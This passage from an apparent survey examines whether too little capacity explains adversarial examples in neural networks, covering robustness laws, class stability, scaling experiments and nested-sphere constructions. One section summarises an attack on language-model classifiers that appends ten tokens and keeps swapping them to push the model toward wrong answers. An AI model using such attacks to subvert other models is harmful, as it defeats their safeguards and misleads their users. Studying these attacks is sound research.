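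This version is weak. Von Berg and colleagues point out that a concentration bound based only on the diameter improves on the bound for arbitrary functions with values between −1 and 1 only if L is below 2 divided by the diameter. The unit ball has diameter 2, so the bound is useful only for L below 1. If a class is large enough to fit the noise, √(n/P) is at most of order 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bound on L is at most a constant.

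Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough for a robust fit on general data. Their theorem is consistent with this but does not prove it for any particular data set. As evidence that their bound is tight, they cite two-layer networks by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj with a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/P). However, the original result divides n by the number of neurons, not by P. Each neuron has about d parameters, so the constant is of order √(nd/P), as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

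Another theorem by Wu and colleagues gives a lower bound on L of order γ · n^(1/d) for networks of any size. The bound grows with n because more points in the same ball are closer together and noise gives some neighbours different labels. For some training sets, a function with Lipschitz constant 2n^(1/d) fits every label. The bound rules out a bounded L only if n grows faster than exponentially in d. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and for CIFAR-10 it is 1.004. The suggestion that more data can harm robustness therefore has no practical importance for images, unless their effective dimension is very low. With dimension 10, the value for MNIST would be 3.0, although the theorem also divides by a constant of several hundred.

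Too little data can also be a problem. The same paper proves that learning a function with a given Lipschitz constant above ½ can require a number of examples exponential in d.

Bubeck and Sellke state their law for squared error, but they also give a version for any bounded loss whose rate of change with the output is limited. For every function in the class, this version limits the gap between training and test loss to order L√(c ln M/(nd)), plus terms that do not depend on L. According to *Does Order Matter*, Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) extended the law to Bregman divergences. These losses measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and they include squared error and common classification losses.

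Even when a model has the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires, training may not find one. Von Berg and colleagues report that Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied this for two kinds of model. Having enough parameters leads to a smooth fit in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights of a wide network barely move during training and the network behaves like a linear function of them. It does not lead to a smooth fit in a random features model, which keeps its hidden weights random and trains only the output weights.

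### Class stability

Rescaling a score changes its Lipschitz constant but not the classifier, as we saw with the three-unit network. The classifier jumps between −1 and 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues instead measure class stability S, the expected distance from a data point to the nearest input that is classified differently. This measure also applies to networks with discontinuous units and to transformers, whose self-attention layers are in general not Lipschitz.

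Their Corollary 6 is a law of robustness for a finite class of M classifiers on an isoperimetric distribution, with ln M ≥ n. Suppose that every classifier in the class has a true error rate of at least γ, because of label noise or because the class is too limited. If n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error rate is at least γ below the best true error rate in the class satisfies

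S < max{ (3K/γ) · √(c ln M/(nd)), √((8c/d) · ln(6K/γ)) },

where K is an absolute constant. The quantity ln M has the role of the number of parameters. If it is about n, the bound on S is of order 1/√d, and a stability that does not shrink with d requires ln M to be of order nd.

The proof replaces the classifier's jump at the decision boundary with a ramp. The ramp depends on the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive where the classifier outputs 1 and negative where it outputs −1. It rises from −1 to 1 as this distance goes from −S/2 to S/2. Its Lipschitz constant is about 2/S, so the argument for smooth functions applies to it. The ramp differs from the classifier only at points within S/2 of the boundary, and by isoperimetry these have probability at most 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)).

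The printed proof assumes that the signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1 whenever the input space is path-connected. This requires the space to contain the straight segment between any two inputs, so it holds for convex spaces but can fail for a horseshoe-shaped one, where the Lipschitz constant can be 2. It is never more than 2, so the error affects only the constants in the result.

A more serious limitation is that isoperimetry alone keeps S small for most classifiers. Under isoperimetry, the signed distance is nearly constant on the data because it is a smooth function. If a classifier gives each answer to a fair share of the inputs, the signed distance is often positive and often negative, so it must nearly always be close to zero. For Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 in 784 dimensions, a classifier of any size that gives each answer to at least 10% of the inputs has a class stability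 of at most about 0.18, while typical inputs are 1.4 apart. This bound is not in von Berg and colleagues' paper.

On such a distribution, only classifiers that output the same label almost everywhere can be much more stable. One such classifier outputs 1 except in a small ball around each training point labeled −1. It fits every label, and its class stability is above 1. By Corollary 6, a class containing such fits for typical random labels must have ln M of order nd. For a task with two common classes, the result is useful mainly when extended to mixtures with one component per class, which von Berg and colleagues mention in a footnote.

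The example with small balls also shows that S does not measure robustness at the training points. If the balls shrink, fresh inputs are slightly farther from the decision boundary and S rises, but a smaller perturbation can change the answer at each training point labelled −1.

### Co-stability and infinite classes

Corollary 6 assumes a finite class because the net argument does not work for class stability. A net of parameter settings does not give a net of classifiers, as von Berg and colleagues show with the score w · tanh(x), where x is a single number and w is the only parameter. The values w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 are close together, but their classifiers disagree at every x except 0. Both classifiers are also highly stable, since each has only one boundary point.

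For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues use the co-stability, the expected absolute value of the score. Dividing it by the score's Lipschitz constant gives the normalized co-stability, which does not change when the score is rescaled. The average distance to the decision boundary is at least this ratio, so the ratio is never larger than S. The ratio depends on the choice of score, so two networks that assign the same label to every input can have different values.

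For scores with bounded parameters, Corollary 15 gives an upper bound of order √(P/(nd)) on the normalized co-stability, apart from logarithmic factors and a term of order 1/√d. A network with far fewer than nd parameters that fits the noise must therefore have a score that is steep or takes values close to zero. The corollary does not limit S itself, because a classifier can be far more stable than its score guarantees. For networks with 32-bit parameters, the finite-class result applies directly, with ln M at most 22.2P.

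### Stability measured in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 units. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and, on MNIST, networks whose units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, and used five random seeds in the experiments.

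They estimated class stability by running several attacks on the test images, at perturbation radii from 0.01 to 2, and recording the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. If no attack succeeded, they recorded 2, which is why they call the results conservative lower bounds. However, a successful attack only gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so the estimates could also be too high.

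On CIFAR-10, class stability and normalized co-stability increased with width and then levelled off. Both followed the same trend as test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not. Convolutional networks and networks with threshold units also became more stable as they grew. Von Berg and colleagues expect stability to level off because the best possible classifier has a finite stability, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far from that classifier, with a test accuracy of only about 50%.

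The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception because their stability at first decreased with width. Von Berg and colleagues attributed this to training time. The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Longer training keeps increasing the margins after the answers are correct. When every network trained for seven passes, stability increased with width throughout. It also increased at larger widths when von Berg and colleagues extended the original experiment to 16,384 units.

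The experiments agree with the law's direction but do not test its prediction that about nd parameters are needed. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had about 440,000 to 36 million weights, so even the largest had less than a quarter of nd. Stability had already begun to level off within this range. The MNIST exception shows that training time can outweigh the effect of size.

In another experiment, von Berg and colleagues trained four-layer networks on a linear task with Gaussian data in 784 dimensions. When the data's variance was small, stability rose with width and then levelled off. At higher variance, which makes the isoperimetry constant c larger, stability no longer rose steadily and fell in the widest networks. They caution that confirming this effect would require testing more widths and more complex data.

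### Robust loss on unseen data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on unseen data. *Does Order Matter* studies this question using the robust loss, the largest squared error within distance ε of a data point.

A perturbation of size ε changes the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lε. If the function has training error T, its average robust loss on the training set is therefore at most (√T + Lε)². On unseen data, this loss is at least σ², since no function can predict the noise. With 5% of labels flipped, a perfect fit, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.04 on the training set and at least 0.19 on unseen data. Most of this gap comes from the noise, and without perturbations the gap would be at least 0.19.

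The paper then asks how large L must be for such a gap to occur. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, the answer is again of order n^(1/d), as in Wu and colleagues' theorem, so considering perturbations does not change the order. For the subset of functions with a small robust loss on the whole distribution, the lower bound on L also depends on ε. As n grows, it approaches

(σ − √(σ² − γ))/ε

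and stops growing. Wu and colleagues' bound applies to the same functions and continues to grow, so the new bound is no stronger, apart from constants that depend on d.

Both bounds are informative only if n is exponentially large in d. The lower bound for the subset requires γ to exceed a multiple of n^(−1/d), and reducing n^(−1/d) to 0.1 in 784 dimensions takes 10⁷⁸⁴ training points. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, P. According to the paper, P appears only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry, so these results do not show how many parameters a network needs for a small robust loss on unseen data.

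## Whether lack of capacity explains adversarial examples in trained networks

If trained networks have adversarial examples because they are too small to be robust, then larger networks should be more robust, and networks known to be large enough should have no adversarial examples after training. Measurements partly support the first prediction, but the second fails even on simple tasks.

### Robust accuracy and size in image classifiers

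Madry and others found that adversarial training works better in larger networks on MNIST, and Li and Li found the same on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how far such improvements go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, using the usual perturbation radius of 0.031 per pixel value.

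They fitted the test loss, which combines performance with and without an attack, to the formula

L = A/P^α + B/n^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the fit for ideal synthetic images, the best use of additional computation is to increase P and n at nearly the same rate, so networks on this task are short of training data as well as parameters.

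The previous best network of this type had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The larger network therefore had more than three times the capacity needed for 71.59% robust accuracy. Increasing both size and data raised robust accuracy to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images.

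According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. If network size grows as the 0.48th power of computation, as in one of the fits, the network would have several trillion parameters. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the measurements, but several trillion parameters is still tiny compared with the exponential sizes in the worst-case theorems.

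The predicted plateau may come from the attacked images rather than the networks. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. Based on their answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the paper classifies 727 of them as invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like a different one. Assuming people would recognize every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist at this radius, but only if every perturbed image keeps its original class. Three raters from the same team are a small sample, but their answers suggest that this assumption often fails.

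*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also found that network size and the amount of training data limit each other. For networks with Lipschitz constant 1, more training data eventually helps less unless the network also grows. Longer training on a fixed data set also brings diminishing gains.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across many image models, attacks succeed 13.4 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in parameters. The average success rate falls from nearly 50% for the small network ResNet50 to below 15% for the much larger DINOv2-G. However, this average covers random perturbations, geometric masks and collections of corrupted or redrawn images. None of these involves a search for the worst perturbation within a radius ε, so a model could do well on all of them and still have adversarial examples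 close to every image.

### Robustness and size in language models

Attacks on language models usually add text instead of perturbing the input within a radius ε, so the lower bounds do not apply directly. If lack of capacity explains adversarial examples, larger models should still be harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on classifiers built from two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The main attack appends ten tokens (words or word fragments) and repeatedly replaces them with others that make the wrong answer more likely. Its success rate is the share of initially correct answers that it turns into wrong ones.

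The effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Even the smallest Pythia model detected spam with 98% accuracy, so models can be accurate on this task at every size without reliably becoming more robust as they grow. Size made no difference in a task that compares the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of four classification tasks.

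Increasing model size improved robustness more once Howe and colleagues trained the models on adversarial examples. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to reach a given robustness, although they needed more computation. At every size studied, attacks still succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. Small models may need more examples because they lack capacity, but these results do not show that a small model cannot represent a robust classifier.

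### Networks large enough for nested spheres

Nobody knows how large a network must be to classify images robustly. For nested spheres, the constructions described earlier give sizes known to be sufficient, so the role of capacity can be tested directly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

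They then searched for errors by moving each point along its own sphere, so that its class never changed. The mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In separate experiments with 10 to 90 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

This network, with 2,000 hidden units, may have been too small. Exact separation needs at least 324, but the smallest construction given earlier has 3,000. Another network in the paper, with eight layers of 2,000 units, is large enough to contain the folding network, which needs only six layers of at most 1,001 units to be robust at ε = 0.1. During training, the eight-layer network's errors were still about as close to typical points as those of smaller networks with the same error rate. These measurements stop once the error rate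 becomes too low to estimate, so they do not show whether the errors eventually disappeared.

A third network gives a clearer answer. Its 1,000 hidden units output the square of a weighted sum, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a new random sample at every step, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range. When they limited the training set to a million points, most coefficients fell outside it (the paper gives 325 in the text and 394 in a figure). This network also made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical point is spread over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An adversary can instead move the point towards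 a direction with a bad coefficient.

The two versions of this network had the same size, so the missing data caused the errors. The training objective can also produce errors by itself. Gilmer and colleagues started the same network from weights that classified every point correctly, then trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again.

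A different experiment in the paper supports the capacity explanation. In 2,000 dimensions, the output of a network with 1,000 squaring units depends on at most half of the input directions, so the network must misclassify some points on the outer sphere. After training, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A network can therefore be too small to classify every point correctly, yet make errors too rarely for a practical accuracy test to detect them.

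### From rare errors to nearby errors

It may seem odd that errors too rare to show up in 20 million tests can lie close to almost every point. The reason is the same concentration of measure as in the law of robustness. Errors that form a single cap are on average farthest from a random point, but in high dimension even a very small cap is close to most of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues show that a classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere has a mean distance to the nearest error of at most about

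Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. For d = 500, this is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one in ten million. The trained ReLU network's errors, at 0.18, were somewhat closer than they had to be.

By the same reasoning, a classifier with a robust test error of at most 1% at ε = 0.1 on the inner sphere must have an ordinary error rate there below about three in a million. This figure is a calculation for the example, not a result from the paper. The limit holds for classifiers of every size. Explaining why these networks are vulnerable therefore reduces to explaining why they make any errors at all, and the cause can be a lack of capacity, a lack of data or the training method.

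The argument is much weaker for images. MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so errors could lie at the extreme end of one of these, far from typical digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set of this kind, containing 1% of the digits, with a mean distance of 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance of only 1.3. Its errors could therefore have been several times farther away without any improvement in accuracy.

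### When training prefers a non-robust network

The networks trained on nested spheres became more accurate with more data, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that for some training sets, ordinary training leads to a non-robust network at every width, even when a robust network of the same width exists.

The simplest example has one training point on each coordinate axis, at distance √d from the origin, with half the points in each class. For d = 784, the points are at distance 28 from the origin and 39.6 from one another. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per point, classify this set correctly. In both, the score is the sum of the outputs of the units for one class minus the sum for the other.

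- In the robust network, unit j outputs max(0, xⱼ/14 − 1). At each training point only its own unit is active, and no perturbation shorter than 14 changes the answer.
- In the non-robust network, unit j outputs max(0, xⱼ/28). At each training point the other 783 units are exactly at the threshold of becoming active. A perturbation can activate all 392 units of the opposite class at once, and a length of just over 1.41 is enough to change the answer.

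Training favours solutions like the second network. With the usual classification losses, the loss continues to fall after the network classifies every training point correctly, because larger weights make the scores larger. Earlier theorems cited by Vardi and colleagues show that the weights then grow in a direction that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising their size while keeping every training score at least 1 in absolute value. In the example, if we rescale each unit's input and output weights to minimise the sum of their squares, the sum of squares over all parameters is 1,572 for the robust network and 56 for the second. Small weights go with a large distance to the boundary in a linear classifier, but the two conflict in this example.

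The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks and training points at distance √d from the origin. It requires the number of points n to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different training points. If neither class is too rare, every network that satisfies the conditions above has an adversarial perturbation of length at most of order √(d/n) at every training point. The same vector works at every training point, up to sign, and is proportional to the sum of the points in one class minus the sum of the points in the other. Since it depends only on the data, it also fools every other two-layer network that training on this data might produce. However, a network with only one hidden unit per training point can be robust, in that changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

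For perpendicular points in 784 dimensions, the theorem allows up to 261 training points. For random points in d dimensions, it allows only √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments well beyond this limit, with up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. A single vector much shorter than √d still changed the answer at every point with nearly the smallest score, and these points made up at least 92% of the training set. With d training points, they varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units, and the length of this vector hardly changed.

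In this setting, additional capacity does not improve robustness. But the result concerns ordinary training, whereas the improvements with size on CIFAR-10 came with adversarial training. The training points are also random and, unlike images, have no clusters. In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary training did mostly produce more stable networks as width increased.

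### Directions that the training data leave open

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer another explanation that does not involve capacity. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, a perturbation can leave the surface in d − k independent directions, and ordinary training data contain no examples off the surface. The number d − k is called the codimension. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked networks trained on two circles, with a codimension of 10 to 500, at least 93% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle.

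Adversarial training fills in some of the missing region by adding a ball of radius ε around each training point. But for a surface of k-dimensional volume V, the n balls fill at most about

(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · nε^k/V

of the region within ε of the surface. This share tends to zero as the codimension grows. For the two parallel sheets described earlier, even the balls around a denser grid of 6,498 training points fill at most about 10% of the region in 500 dimensions.

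This percentage makes the gaps look larger than they are. Every point on the sheets is within 0.25 of one of the 6,498 training points, so by Pythagoras the balls of radius 1 contain everything within 0.968 of the sheets. Nearly all of the missing volume is in the thin layer between 0.968 and 1, which holds most of the volume in 500 dimensions. Any adversarial example at a radius below 0.968 is therefore an error inside a training ball, so adversarial training did not fit its training set robustly. Even with the denser grid, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with the original 450 points, although a single facet is enough for this task.

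The nearest-neighbour rule does well here because it also gives the right answer outside the balls. A point at height ε above one sheet is at least 2 − ε from every training point on the other sheet, so the rule is right if the nearest training point on its own sheet is at a horizontal distance of less than 2√(1 − ε). The point lies in one of the balls only if this distance is at most √(1 − ε²). For k-dimensional sheets, the balls therefore need about (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour rule. At ε = 0.5, this factor is 2.7 for k = 2 and 135 for k = 10.

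However, the advantage depends on a dense sample. Suppose the training set consists of a million random points on the spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A new point on the outer sphere is then typically about 1.64 from the nearest training point on its own sphere, but only about 1.47 from the nearest one on the inner sphere. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore gets almost the entire outer sphere wrong, even without perturbations. (These distances were worked out for this comparison.)

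*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the same distances more effectively. It proposes linking any two points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2 apart, so they all link to one another, while points on the outer sphere are too far from everything to have any links. A small perturbation does not change this pattern, and the paper argues that a modest sample is enough for a nearly perfect robust classifier. Even a small training set can therefore contain the information needed for robustness on this task, although standard networks do not extract it.

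On MNIST, the evidence for nearest neighbours is mixed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked an adversarially trained network with changes of up to 0.5 in each pixel value, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The nearest-neighbour rule classified 78% of the same images correctly, but the attack was not designed for it. An attack that was designed for nearest neighbours made the rule misclassify images and left the network largely unaffected. No classifier could be fully robust to changes of 0.5, because they exceed half the separation between MNIST classes, and that half is about 0.37.

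### Large linear regions and many facets

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, train for robustness by making the linear regions around training points larger. We might instead expect a robust network to divide its input space very finely, because a robust boundary between nested spheres has at least 10¹⁹⁹ facets at ε = 0.1.

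Croce and colleagues use two distances for each input, the distance to the edge of its activation cell and the distance at which that cell's affine formula would change the answer. No perturbation shorter than both distances can change the network's answer. If the second distance is smaller, it is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever either distance is below a chosen target.

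The table shows the results for a convolutional network on MNIST when each pixel value can change by up to 0.1. The robust test error lies between the share of test images for which the researchers found an adversarial example and the share for which they could not rule one out.

| Training | Adversarial example found | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 3.0% | 100% |
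| Adversarial, with larger regions | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Larger regions made the robustness of the adversarially trained network provable, but did not make the network harder to attack. Croce and colleagues also compared the full penalty with a version that ignores the edges of the regions. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, an attack found perturbations with an average length of 1.69 under either version. The average length below which they could rule out adversarial examples was 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 without the edge term. No hidden unit switches on or off within a region, so larger regions leave a verification program with far fewer cases to check.

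This does not conflict with the lower bound on facets, because the bound applies to the whole boundary, while the penalty affects only the cells around training points. For example, a network with enough units can keep every unit off within distance 1.1 of the centre of the spheres and switch them on farther out. The inner sphere and all its perturbations up to 0.1 then lie in one linear region, and the boundary outside that region still has its 10¹⁹⁹ facets.

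The outer sphere cannot have the same property. If every point on it were at least some fixed distance from the edge of its cell, neighbouring points would share a cell, so the whole sphere would lie in one cell. Cells are convex, so this cell would also contain the inner sphere, and one affine function cannot separate the two spheres. A finite training set avoids this problem because the cell edges can run between the points. Fitting a finite set can also require far fewer facets. In Piwek and colleagues' example in the plane, adversarial training roughly halved the number of boundary pieces.

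Robustness also does not require large regions. The one-layer network with 6,000 units described earlier is robust at ε = 0.1 on both spheres. But each of the 500 coordinates has 12 breakpoints, many near typical values, so a random point on the inner sphere is on average about 0.00004 from the edge of its cell. The guarantee based on cell edges would therefore cover less than a thousandth of this network's actual robustness.
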